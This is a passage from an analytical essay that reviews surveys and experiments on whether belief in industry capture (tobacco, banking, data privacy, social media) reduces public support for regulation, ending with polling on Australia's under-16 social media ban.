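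Distrust of government, by contrast, was associated with lower support for some tobacco rules. Schmidt, Kowitt and colleagues (2018), in *Attitudes towards Potential New Tobacco Control Regulations among U.S. Adults*, asked 4,337 Americans whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, should adopt four new rules. People who trusted the federal government more were more likely to support bans on sweet flavours in e-cigarettes and small cigars. The odds of support were about a fifth higher with each step up a five-point trust scale. Trust had no detectable association with support for a menthol ban or lower nicotine levels. This resembles the weak link that Pitlik and Kouba found between confidence in the state and support for intervention.

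### Which came first?

All of these surveys either questioned people at one time or compared beliefs that may have changed together. Learning that the industry interferes in policy may lead people to support strict rules. But people who already support strict rules may also be more willing to believe bad things about the companies, or may follow tobacco news and so hear about the lobbying.

Tobacco laws may also change people's beliefs. Hammond and colleagues found that smokers who faced tighter limits on smoking in bars and restaurants had stronger beliefs against the industry. They suggest that tobacco laws may shape attitudes to the companies even when this isn't their purpose. *The Tobacco Control Scale as a research tool*, a review of studies that rate how strict countries' tobacco policies are, reports that smokers in EU countries with stricter policies were more concerned about the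 effects of smoking, and that support for tobacco policies was higher in countries with more concerned smokers. Laws might raise concern, which might increase support and lead to more laws.

Hammond and colleagues also interviewed most of their smokers again about eight months later. Smokers who had thought badly of the industry at the start were no more likely than others to have quit, but those whose opinion of it had worsened in the meantime were more likely to have quit. Their worsening opinion may have helped them quit, or they may have quit for other reasons and then found it easier to condemn the companies whose products they no longer bought.

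Smoking is a further complication because it affects both beliefs and support. In Hong Kong, 23% of smokers had strong beliefs against the industry, compared with 48% of people who had never smoked, and smokers were less than half as likely to want sales banned. Yao and colleagues analysed smokers and non-smokers separately and found the link in both groups. But smokers also differ from one another, and one who is desperate to quit may both resent the companies and welcome a ban as help.

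Reverse causation could even hide a harmful effect. Believing in industry interference might make some people see tobacco laws as pointless. But if the people who notice interference are mostly those who already care about tobacco control, surveys would still find higher support among people who believe in it.

An American study that Chen and colleagues describe partly avoids the problem by comparing media markets, because individuals don't choose how much anti-industry advertising their market receives. Jeff Niederdeppe and colleagues found that people in markets with more of this advertising were more likely to support bans on indoor smoking, but not bans on tobacco advertising. This is still weak evidence, since campaigners may buy more advertising where the public already agrees with them.

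### Showing people the court's findings

In May 2017, a few months before the companies published their corrective statements, Matheny and colleagues surveyed 2,010 American adults from a panel chosen to represent the country. All respondents read the statements and ten findings from the racketeering case, including that the companies had committed fraud, were likely to keep doing so, and had concealed research. Respondents were randomly assigned to give their opinions on tobacco policy either before or after reading.

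The table shows some of the results, giving the share who agreed with each statement about lawmakers and the share who strongly favoured each policy.

| Opinion | Answered before reading | Answered after reading | Significant difference in average answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers should trust tobacco companies as much as other companies | 32% | 24% | Yes |
| Lawmakers should let tobacco companies or their lobbyists help write laws | 20% | 20% | No |
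| Require large graphic warnings on packs | 51% | 56% | Yes |
| Require shops to post the number of a quitline | 43% | 50% | Yes |
| Ban menthol in cigarettes | 41% | 43% | No |
| Cut nicotine to a level that is not addictive | 55% | 55% | No |

Of the 12 policies in the survey, only the warnings and the quitline signs gained significant support, and the combined score for all 12 did not change detectably (p = 0.22). With 12 tests, those two gains could easily be due to chance. Support for the nicotine policy did not increase significantly, even though respondents had just read that the companies deliberately designed cigarettes to be more addictive.

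One reason may be that most people had already made up their minds. Among those who hadn't yet read anything, every policy had majority support, and 76% at least somewhat favoured cutting nicotine. Another may be that the reading was short and people saw it only once. Still, average support did not fall for any policy, so learning that the industry had committed fraud, and would probably continue to, did not make people think that rules against it were futile.

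However, the reading was mostly about how the companies had deceived smokers and did not cover their influence over lawmakers. In the model's terms, the study tested what happens when people think worse of an industry, with the perceived chance of capture largely unchanged.

The same survey did include a question about capture. Respondents said what lawmakers should do if a tobacco company or its lobbyist had written or influenced a law. The answers hardly differed between the two halves of the sample. Overall, 35.8% wanted lawmakers to remove the law and start over, 30.8% wanted them to revise it, 4.2% wanted them to leave it alone and 28.2% weren't sure.

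So two-thirds of people responded to a captured law by asking for a better one. This answer fits someone who sees little value in captured rules but thinks sound ones are still possible, which a capture fatalist does not. The options may have encouraged it, because none of them let respondents scrap the law without replacing it, which some of the people who weren't sure may have wanted. It is also easy to tell a pollster that lawmakers should start again, and in practice a rewrite gives lobbyists another chance to shape the law.

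When respondents were asked which lawmakers a tobacco lobbyist was least likely to influence, 41.1% chose local lawmakers, 10% national and 6% state, while 41.7% weren't sure. Lobbyists also thought local lawmakers were the least likely to be influenced. People who think capture is worse at some levels of government can support moving the decision to another level instead of giving up on it, but pre-emption removes that option.

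In a 2026 experiment, Freeman and colleagues tried to improve people's opinion of a tobacco company instead of damaging it. Brazilians who watched a video about a fictitious company's good works thought better of the company and were more likely to see its cigarettes as less harmful than competitors' products, but their overall support for tobacco control policies did not change significantly. Whether researchers tried to improve or damage people's opinions of tobacco companies, those opinions have been easier to change than views on tobacco policy.

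### Alcohol, gambling and food

Tobacco may be a special case because almost nobody defends the industry now. *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy*, a review of earlier reviews, found that companies selling alcohol and sugary drinks use much the same political methods. But these companies have a better reputation, and governments often treat them as partners.

*Public opinion on policy interventions for regulating four unhealthy commodity industries* (Reed, Buss and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 12,271 British adults from February and March 2023. Respondents said whether they agreed that all government health policy should be protected from the influence of each industry and its representatives. They also gave their views on levies that companies pay to the government and on taxes that raise prices.

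| Industry | Protect health policy from it | Make it pay a levy | Use tax to raise its prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 76% | 74% | not reported |
| Tobacco | 75% | 77% | 61% |
| Alcohol | 70% | 62% | 38% |
| Unhealthy food and drink | 68% | 60% | 43% |

Even for food and alcohol, more than two-thirds of people wanted to keep industry influence out of health policy, and 88% thought that organisations giving evidence to the government or to parliamentary committees should have to declare who funds them. People clearly dislike the idea of capture. But the survey didn't measure whether they thought it was happening or could be prevented, so some of them may be fatalists.

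Higher support for levies than for taxes suggests that people like measures that seem to make companies pay. Companies may pass the cost of a levy on to customers, but a tax designed to raise prices makes the cost to customers obvious. This fits the climate experiment by Menon and colleagues, in which support fell when people read that new rules would burden small firms and largely spare big ones.

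Some evidence suggests that people who know less about industry interference care less about it. *Exploring public support for novel tobacco and alcohol control policies*, which used British surveys from 2021 to 2023, found that people from less advantaged backgrounds gave less support to limits on industry influence. The researchers suggest that better-off people may be more aware of what the companies do, or more critical of it. If awareness explains the difference, then it raises demand for protection. But the evidence is only a correlation, and class differences in opinion have many other possible causes.

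High support does not guarantee regulation. *An examination of public support for 35 nutrition interventions across seven countries* found that most of the measures were popular in most of the countries. The researchers partly blamed fierce resistance from the food industry for governments not having already adopted them. Industries seem able to ignore stated support easily unless people act on it.

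### Warning people before the industry speaks

In an Australian experiment, *Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017), researchers warned people that an industry would try to influence them, then had a fictional industry spokesperson try to do so. They assigned 6,000 adults to one of four proposals: a tax on sugary drinks, a tax on alcohol, and separate bans on sports sponsorship by the makers of each.

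Each of five groups heard a different version of a mock radio segment. The control group heard only a short introduction on the seriousness of obesity or alcohol-related harm. The second group also heard a public health advocate argue for the policy. For the third group, the advocate also warned that the industry could not be trusted and would try to turn people against the policy, then rebutted its likely arguments. Psychologists call this an inoculation message, because it exposes people to a weakened form of an argument to help them resist the real one. The fourth group heard the advocate's basic case and a mother's story about trying to protect her teenage daughter from sugary drinks or alcohol. The fifth group heard the basic case, the inoculation message and the mother's story.

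About two weeks later, 3,285 of them returned and listened to an industry spokesperson argue against the policy, citing personal responsibility and government intrusion. The table compares each group's support with the control group's on a seven-point scale.

| What people had heard | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later, after the industry's message |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.26 |
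| Arguments and a warning about the industry | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.31 |
| Arguments and the mother's story | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| Arguments, warning and story | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.28 |

Only the version with the mother's story and no warning raised support immediately. The warning made no detectable difference until people had heard from the industry. After that, people who had received the warning were more supportive than the control group. But people who had heard only the plain arguments were about as supportive, and none of the longer messages did significantly better than those arguments. The warning may also have lowered people's opinion of the industry for longer. Two weeks later, people who had heard it without the story still thought worse of the industry than the control group did, but people who had heard only the arguments did not.

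Everyone in the second round heard the industry's message, so the experiment can't show whether the earlier messages protected people or just took time to work. Nearly half of the original participants had also dropped out. The earlier messages were all weak compared with the industry's. Among people who took part in both rounds, average support fell from 4.87 to 3.79, a drop more than three times as large as the advantage any earlier message gave.

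The warning is useful evidence on fatalism because it resembles what campaigners tell the public about capture. People who heard that a rich industry was about to manipulate the debate did not become less supportive of regulating it, either immediately or two weeks later. However, the advocate then answered the industry's arguments, which implied that people could resist them, and nobody was told that the industry would get its way regardless. Participants also had no petition to sign or politician to write to, so the researchers could not tell whether the warning was self-undermining in Levine's sense, leaving people in agreement but less inclined to act.

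## Did scandal and distrust raise support for regulating banks?

News of bank scandals often covers the industry's influence over officials as well as its treatment of customers, unlike the court's findings on tobacco. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers reported that banks had cheated their customers and that the officials who should have stopped them were too close to the banks. Political scientists have used both kinds of story in experiments, including articles that blame a scandal on regulatory capture.

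### Scandal stories in six countries

Culpepper, Jung and Lee (*Banklash*, 2024) surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the United States in early 2020. They then invited them all back for two experiments, each of which drew about 17,500 people.

In the first experiment, each person read one mock news article based on real coverage. The control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour in France. Five other groups read about a real scandal at a bank in their own country. One article gave only the facts of the scandal, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. Two added comments from a political party, one from the left and the other from the right. Another followed a victim. The last blamed the scandal on banks' capture of regulators and politicians, for example through the revolving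 door.

Everyone then rated how much they agreed with six statements, and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 1 to 5. One statement was that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. Another was that the government should not regulate banks too heavily, and agreeing with it counted as opposing regulation.

All five scandal articles raised support for regulation. The plain article and the one quoting the left raised it by 0.10 points, the victim's story by 0.11, the capture article by 0.12 and the one quoting the right by 0.13. The differences between the articles are small enough to be due to chance. A rise of 0.12 is equivalent to about one reader in eight moving up a full point and nobody else moving. Another group read a flattering article about the bank and its chief executive, which had no detectable effect.

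The second experiment, between August and October 2020, tested the capture article again with a different bank and a different scandal.

| Country | Bank in the first experiment | Did the five scandal articles together raise support? | Bank in the second experiment | Effect of the new capture article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Westpac | Yes | Commonwealth Bank | +0.09 |
| France | Société Générale | Yes | BNP Paribas | +0.10 |
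| Germany | Deutsche Bank | Yes | Wirecard | Not detectable |
| Switzerland | UBS | Not detectably | Raiffeisen | Not detectable |
| United Kingdom | Lloyds | Not detectably | RBS | +0.10 |
| United States | Wells Fargo | Yes | Goldman Sachs | Not detectable |

Across all six countries, the new capture article raised support by 0.06, half as much as the first one. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect in Switzerland to the Swiss trusting their banks more. They blame the particular article for the results in Germany and the United States, and in the United States also the heated election campaign. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

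### Did the capture story work best?

An early abstract by Culpepper, in *Does Media Coverage of Bank Scandals Increase Preferences for Financial Regulation?*, makes a stronger claim, that coverage tying scandals to political capture shifts preferences "the most consistently". The published paper's abstract omits this claim, but the paper itself includes a narrower version. In the first experiment, the capture article moved opinion most consistently from country to country, so the researchers chose it for the second.

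Consistency here means how regularly the article had an effect across countries. Its average effect was no larger than that of the other articles. Each article had only about 350 readers per country, and the researchers had planned for an effect of 0.4, more than three times what they found, so chance probably played a large part in which countries showed a significant result. The second capture article had an effect in only three of six countries. The evidence suggests that stories about capture raise support for regulation about as much as other scandal stories do.

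That is still useful evidence on fatalism. The plain article and the capture article both described a bank's misconduct, but only the capture article added that the bank's overseers were in league with the industry. If that news discouraged people, readers of the capture article should have wanted less regulation than readers of the plain one, but they wanted about the same amount.

The comparison has limits. Readers learned that banks had captured their regulators, not that they always will. One of the six statements was that former officials shouldn't work for banks they used to regulate, so people who had just read about the revolving door could support a remedy for it. The others were mostly about what the government should do, and people can agree that it should act even if they expect it to fail.

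The effect also depends on the kind of capture described. When Menon and colleagues told Americans that climate rules would spare big companies and hurt small ones, support fell. As a share of the scale's length, the drop was more than twice the increase produced by the bank stories. Those stories described overseers who had been too soft, and stricter regulation is the obvious remedy for that.

### Telling readers not to expect good regulators

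An earlier Australian experiment came closer to testing fatalism. In late 2017, the government set up a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, into misconduct in banking in response to a series of scandals. The commission heard that advisers at Commonwealth Bank had charged fees to dead clients, in some cases for more than a decade. For *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* (2021), Culpepper and Lee surveyed 1,200 Australians just after the commission's last hearings in 2018.

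Some respondents read an article that described the dead clients and ended with a call to break up the banks. Others read about the failures of the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). One penalty had been so small that Commonwealth Bank executives worried it made the bank look bad. The second article ended with a call for heavy fines and jail terms.

A third group read a shorter version of both stories under the headline "ASIC is captured by the big banks". Its last paragraphs, taken from a newspaper column, came close to capture fatalism. They said that governments of either party didn't seem to want tough regulators, that effective ones were unlikely to appear, and that real competition would always be better anyway. Culpepper and Lee expected this article to have the least effect because it mixed two explanations of the scandal.

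All three articles made people much angrier and more disgusted. The capture article and the one about dead clients raised both feelings by about a point on a five-point scale. But none of the articles changed support for bank regulation in the sample as a whole. Only the quarter of respondents who identified with no party changed their views, and only after reading the capture article. It made them more supportive of regulation, and also of breaking up the banks and taking them to court, although it had proposed neither.

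Each group had only about 60 such people, and Culpepper and Lee are very cautious about generalising from the result. Some of the questions also offered a way around a captured regulator. One proposed moving consumer protection from ASIC to a regulator more independent of the banks, and 80% of those who answered supported the move. As in the American tobacco survey, people who think one authority is captured may simply prefer another.

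An appendix to the study offers some evidence, to which I would give little weight, that fatalism may also have played a role. Culpepper and Lee tried to estimate how much of the capture article's effect on people without a party came from anger. They found that anger raised support by 0.25, while everything else about the article lowered it by 0.19, for a net rise of 0.06. We would expect this pattern if news of capture both angered and discouraged people. But the estimate assumes that nothing else affected both anger and support, and fairly modest violations of that assumption would erase the result. The net rise of 0.06 is also hard to reconcile with the significant increase reported for the same group.

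### Anger and action

CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a summary of the larger project for its European Union funders, also attributes the effect of the scandal stories on support for regulation to anger. The published paper compares two other explanations, that the stories taught people something new or that they only reminded people of what they already knew. The evidence leaned towards learning, though the data couldn't cleanly separate the two. Learning and anger can go together, since people often get angry about what they have just learned.

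Anger fades, so it matters how long the effects last. Culpepper and colleagues asked for people's opinions right after they read the articles, and the paper doesn't estimate how long the change lasted. The second experiment took place months after the first but used a new article, so it measured a new effect, not whether the first one had lasted.

It's also unclear whether these readers would have acted on their views. According to the Banklash project's website, the experiments also looked at how likely people were to take part in politics, but the paper's results concern only what people want.

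A later experiment by the same team offers more evidence on political action. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) had people in France, Germany, the UK and the United States read real coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data. In all four countries, readers wanted more regulation of technology companies and considered the issue more important. Readers who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action, but this is a correlation based on what people said they would do.

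Even so, the result is more like that of the Indian video on health care fraud than that of Levine and Stiles's adverts about a rigged system.

### Scandal as a way out of capture

In their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Lee turn these findings into a theory of how the public can sometimes beat big business. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, they explained that companies usually win fights over regulation because few voters follow those fights. Many people are unhappy with how much power companies have, but nobody has mobilised them. The political scientist V. O. Key called such views latent opinion. A scandal angers people and gives them all the same simple story at the same time. Somebody then has to use the moment to push through a law, which Culpepper and Lee think takes unusual persistence.

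Culpepper and Lee's main example is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which tightened American financial regulation after the crisis. In April 2010, Senate Republicans were blocking the bill. On 27 April, the Democratic senator Carl Levin led an 11-hour interrogation of executives from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, as Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts. He read out emails in which employees had called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Republican resistance collapsed almost overnight, and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee argue that opposing the bill had become too embarrassing, although nobody in Congress had changed their mind about it.

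*The Art of the Shitty Deal* (2022), by Culpepper and Lee, reports a 2016 online experiment that tested part of this account. Compared with a control group, people who read coverage presenting Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of banking felt more negative, blamed banks more for the crisis and wanted more regulation of markets. This supports the claim that the hearings could have changed opinion, but it can't show that public opinion moved the senators.

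On this theory, capture is normal and scandals interrupt it. Companies then try to win back what they lost. In 2018, Congress exempted more banks from some of Dodd–Frank's requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects this kind of erosion, but he also described a case in which voters responded by demanding stricter rules. California passed a privacy law in 2018, and technology companies immediately began trying to weaken it. The campaigner behind the law, Alastair Mactaggart, then wrote a stricter one that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% of voters approved it in 2020. These voters were offered a specific defence against capture, while most people who are asked about regulation are not.

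Critics have questioned whether scandals still have this effect. Prospect's reviewer asked whether it is already a "historical artefact", since the book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old and Americans increasingly get their news from partisan sources. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats but 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The media scholar Dave Karpf praised the book's evidence but pointed out that scandals need news organisations to publicise them, and billionaires have been buying those organisations. If they can stop a scandal from spreading, they can also prevent it from disrupting capture.

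Lee also conceded in the interview that the average effect of corporate scandals on regulation might be small and not very positive. The book shows that scandals can defeat a powerful industry, but gives little idea of how often they do. Culpepper nevertheless expects a scandal over AI, perhaps a safety failure or a financial crash, to lead to major regulation.

### Doubting the rules and still wanting them

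Outside experiments, many people have combined deep distrust of bank regulators with support for regulation. In a 2017 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 48% of Americans had "hardly any confidence" in Wall Street, and the same share had hardly any in its regulators (Ekins 2017, *Findings from the Cato Institute 2017 Financial Regulation Survey*). Three-quarters thought regulators cared more about their own jobs and ambitions than about Americans' well-being. And 72% doubted that the rules adopted since 2008 would make future crises less likely, including 24% who thought the rules would make crises more likely.

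Even so, 41% wanted more regulation of banks, 33% wanted the same amount and 25% wanted less. If 72% doubted the new rules and 74% wanted regulation kept or increased, at least 46% of Americans held both views. Likewise, at least 13% doubted the new rules and wanted more regulation, about a third of everyone who wanted more.

Most of the doubters don't seem to have been fatalists. In the same survey, 64% agreed that regulators could help prevent another crisis, so at least 36% of Americans thought that regulators could help but that the rules regulators had been given wouldn't. In the support model, these people doubt a particular set of rules but still put a high value on sound ones.

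Ekins argues that the public wants better regulation, not more of it. When asked what was wrong with federal oversight of banks, only 18% of respondents said there were too few rules, while 40% said the government fails to enforce the rules it has and 23% said it has the wrong kinds of rules. But stricter enforcement is also a form of regulation, and many people would see a government that doesn't enforce its rules on banks as captured. The survey does show that people who want "more regulation" may not want new laws. Respondents weren't asked whether banks control their regulators, so we can't tell how many had capture in mind.

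### Why the pressure on banks faded

It is hard to say how far support for bank regulation fell after the crisis, because pollsters asked different questions in different years. The best early figure comes from an October 2010 survey of about 54,000 Americans, which Pagliari, Phillips and Young (2020) analysed in *The Financialization of Policy Preferences*. Roughly 65% supported the Dodd–Frank Act, which the question described as protecting consumers from abusive lending, regulating high-risk investments and letting the government shut down failing firms. By early 2017, 49% of Americans thought financial regulation had not gone far enough and 42% thought it had gone too far, according to *Public remains divided over role of government in financial regulation* (Smith, 2017).

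Some of that apparent drop must come from the wording, because a person who backed the law in 2010 and was satisfied with it had no reason to ask for more in 2017. Smith also found that views had barely changed over the previous several years, so any real drop probably came soon after the law passed.

Fatalism about regulators is a poor explanation for the partisan gap in support for regulation, because the two parties distrusted regulators about equally. In the Cato survey, 48% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats had hardly any confidence in financial regulators. Yet in Smith's figures, 62% of Democrats wanted regulation to go further, compared with 31% of Republicans.

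Doubts that the rules will work do follow party lines. In the Cato survey, 87% of Donald Trump's voters and 54% of Hillary Clinton's didn't expect the post-2008 rules to make crises less likely. But as with climate taxes, people who dislike a policy for other reasons readily agree that it won't work. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think that regulation usually does more harm than good (78% against 48%) and that it holds back innovation and growth. People can object to regulation's effects in this way without believing that banks control the regulators.

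In Pagliari and colleagues' analysis, the odds that a Republican supported Dodd–Frank were about a tenth of those for an otherwise similar Democrat. The Banklash researchers, however, found that partisanship did not drive views on bank regulation in any of their six countries, and found the same when they repeated the survey in four of them, including the United States, in 2023. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the surveys asked different questions. Pagliari and colleagues used a question about a law that Democrats had passed, and Smith's asked people to judge the government's record, while the Banklash surveys asked about jail terms, bonuses and tax loopholes without mentioning a party. Many Republicans who opposed Dodd–Frank may still have wanted bankers punished.

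Pagliari and colleagues mainly studied whether owning shares makes people more likely to agree with banks, and found that it does, slightly. Stock owners had about 10% lower odds of supporting Dodd–Frank than similar people who owned none, a difference of no more than about two percentage points. Even if every American without shares had bought some after 2010, this effect would explain very little of a large fall in support.

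Fading attention fits the evidence better. The Banklash team used software to analyse newspaper coverage of banks from 2007 to 2018. Immediately after the crisis, stories about regulation appeared alongside stories about the crisis and the bailouts, but from 2012 they rose and fell with coverage of scandals. The chapter *Reform in retreat* argues that the American media stayed receptive to arguments for deregulated markets, and that the push for a new approach after the crisis did not last. Distrust lasted much longer. The share of Americans with hardly any confidence in Wall Street was 11% around 2000, peaked at 57% during the crisis and was still 48% in 2017.

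People went on distrusting the banks after they had stopped hearing much about them. Hearing less about them would have reduced active demand for regulation more than stated support, since legislators have little to fear from voters who want strict rules but aren't watching. In 2017, about half of Americans told pollsters that financial regulation had not gone far enough, but Congress loosened it the next year.

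## Do people who feel powerless over their data still want it regulated?

People with phones deal with the data industry every day, usually by clicking "agree", so they have plenty of chances to conclude that they can't control what companies learn about them. Studies find that people who feel this way tend to do less to protect their privacy, but the feeling does not seem to have turned people against privacy laws.

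### Resignation and privacy cynicism

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe "digital resignation" as the condition of people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance, since there is little point in adjusting privacy settings that won't change what companies know. They also argue that companies benefit from this feeling and encourage it through their routine practices.

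Privacy policies are a plausible example. In a survey of 5,101 Americans for Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 56% said they often clicked "agree" without reading the policy, and 69% saw the policies as just something to get past.

Turow's surveys count people as resigned if they agree both that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they have come to accept having little of it, so someone who doesn't care what marketers know is not resigned. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) reported in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* that Americans felt helpless to control how firms use their data and believed that this use harmed them.

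For *Privacy cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) held twelve focus groups with 96 internet users in Berlin and Frankfurt, and also ran online discussions. Many participants felt uncertain, powerless and mistrustful, and some concluded that protecting their privacy was futile. One said that anyone who wanted to hide their digital footprint would have to drop out and live in the mountains. Hoffmann and colleagues call this attitude privacy cynicism, though it is closer to fatalism than to cynicism in the sense used so far. They think it helps people cope by letting them keep using services they distrust without feeling inconsistent, much as people may rationalise a law they can't stop.

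In *Data capitalism and the user*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini later turned the idea into a survey measure with four parts: mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation. They surveyed 1,008 Germans with it in 2017. According to a summary by Grant (2021), also titled *Data Capitalism and the User*, powerlessness was the most common of the four and resignation, the sense that protection is futile, the least common. People who worried more about privacy also did more to protect it.

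### Protecting oneself and wanting protection

*Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* found in a national survey of 993 Americans that people who scored higher on privacy cynicism did less to protect themselves. Cynicism also changed how closely people's behaviour matched their sense of being at risk.

In *Lower cynicism, not higher literacy, promotes protective behavior* (2025), people who understood privacy better did less to protect themselves, while less cynical people did more. These are correlations, so failing to protect oneself could also cause cynicism. If cynicism is a way of coping, as Hoffmann and colleagues argue, some people may become cynical because they never changed their privacy settings.

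There is less evidence on how resignation relates to support for laws. Many participants in *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) had resigned themselves to companies collecting their data, but they still wanted a system that let them control how it was used. They also trusted public institutions, and the study suggests that public oversight could make people more willing to share data.

Resignation could even increase demand for regulation, since people who can't protect their own data need a law more. For example, someone may think refusing cookies is useless because no law stops companies from tracking people in other ways, and support a ban on tracking for the same reason.

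*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation in policymaking* (2024) extends the idea of digital resignation from users to policymakers and connects weak American regulation with the flow of data to China. If policymakers are resigned, the public could want rules as much as before and still not get them.

### How many doubters wanted more regulation

Pew Research Center asked about both kinds of doubt in its 2023 survey. The table combines figures from the main report and its first chapter, *Views of data privacy risks, personal data and digital privacy laws*.

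| Americans' views in May 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust themselves to make the right decisions about their personal information | 78% |
| Doubt that anything they do to manage their privacy will make much difference | 61% |
| Have little or no trust that social media leaders will admit to misusing data and take responsibility | 77% |
| Have little or no trust that the government will hold those leaders accountable | 71% |
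| Want more regulation of what companies can do with customers' personal information | 72% |
| Want less regulation of it | 7% |

The published figures don't show how the people who doubted the government answered the question about regulation, but they do limit the possible answers. If 71% of Americans doubted that the government would hold social media leaders accountable and 72% wanted more regulation, at least 43% held both views, which is at least six in ten of the doubters. Because only 7% wanted less regulation, no more than one doubter in ten can have wanted less. By the same reasoning, more than half of the people who doubted that their own actions mattered wanted more regulation.

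Doubt about accountability is fairly close to an expectation of capture, although some people may just think the government is slow. The regulation question named no particular law, so people could imagine one that works. Most also had little to compare it with, as 72% said they understood little or nothing about existing privacy laws, up from 63% in 2019.

Disappointment doesn't seem to have reduced support much. SouthGATV's *Most Americans want the government to do more to protect our data* reported on an earlier Pew survey, from 2019, in which 75% wanted more regulation but few expected to get it. Congress passed no general privacy law over the next four years, and support was still 72% in 2023.

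### Too much power, and what to do about it

In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, a survey of 10,133 U.S. adults in February 2024, 78% said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72% in 2020. About half (51%) wanted more regulation of major technology companies, 31% wanted the same amount and 16% wanted less.

In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that social media companies had too much political power (84% against 74%) but less likely to want more regulation (45% against 60%). Seeing companies as powerful doesn't necessarily put people off regulating them, though, because both views became more common among Democrats between 2020 and 2024. The share who saw too much power rose from 63% to 74%, and the share who wanted more regulation rose from 46% to 60%. Republicans hardly changed on either question.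 The gap between the parties may come from their general views of government, or from the kind of power they have in mind, since 71% of Republicans thought that big technology companies favoured liberals.

Newer polls found similar suspicion. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports a December 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, in which 61% of registered voters said big technology companies had too much influence over policy in Washington. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) describes a YouGov poll in which 71% of adults said the companies had too much power and 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them. Only 3% opposed using those laws, so almost none of the people who thought the companies were too powerful could have opposed it. But these polls don't show how many people think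 nobody can stop the companies.

Support for regulation depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% wanted firmer oversight, including most Republicans and most Democrats. Yet Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* found that a majority opposed government oversight of the platforms. One possible reason is that "oversight" makes some people think of officials deciding what users may post.

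Support is higher for specific rules to protect children. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 194* (2026) reports that 78% of Americans wanted social media companies to check users' ages, up from 71% in 2023. Support for limiting the time that minors spend on social media rose from 69% to 78%. These increases came while companies visibly fought such rules and Congress failed to act. More than a dozen states passed laws on minors' access, and NetChoice, a trade group backed by Meta, TikTok and Snap, sued to stop laws that require age checks, arguing that they violate free speech. Congress had still passed no law to protect children on social media by August 2026, according to Lange and Rozen.

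### Australia's age limit

Australia went further. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$50 million for platforms that don't comply. Meta had urged Parliament to wait for the results of a trial of age-checking technology, and Reddit challenged the law in the High Court within days of its taking effect.

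*Australians back under-16 social media ban but doubt efficacy* (Watson, 2025) describes a survey of more than 800 parents, teachers and young people, published just before the ban took effect. In the survey, 73% favoured the ban and 74% doubted that it would work, so at least 47% held both views. This means at least 63% of the doubters supported the ban.

The doubts turned out to be reasonable. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, surveyed children and parents just before the law took effect and again about three months later. Children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the ban, according to Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026), and parents had become less aware of what their children did online. Greenhalgh's *Majority of teens still using social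 media despite Federal Government ban*, published five months into the ban, reported a separate YouGov survey of 1,500 people aged 13 to 15, which found that 85% used social media daily.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s was often easy to get around. In *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, Swan and Gossling (2026) describe a 14-year-old who recovered his Snapchat account in seconds by having his mother scan her face.

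Support for Australia's social media ban for under-16s held up even though most of them kept using the restricted platforms. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* put support at 79% in the week the law began. Six months later, *Most under-16s still using social media despite ban* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a survey by the research company Pureprofile in which 78% of under-16s were still using the platforms and 76% of respondents supported the ban. The latest figure, in Xinhua's *Parents back Australia's under-16 social media ban despite daily use* (2026), comes from parents of young children in Western Australia.

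| When the result came out | People surveyed | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025, before the law took effect | More than 800 parents, teachers and young people | 73% |
| December 2025, the week it took effect | 1,598 adults | 79% |
| June 2026 | 1,025 parents, teachers and young people | 76% |
| October 2026 | 726 parents of children aged 0 to 8 in Western Australia | 88% |

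The first and third surveys covered the same kinds of people, so they make the fairest comparison. Between those surveys, the ban went from untested to widely evaded, but support didn't fall. The October figure shouldn't count as a rise, because parents of young children have more to gain from the ban than most people.

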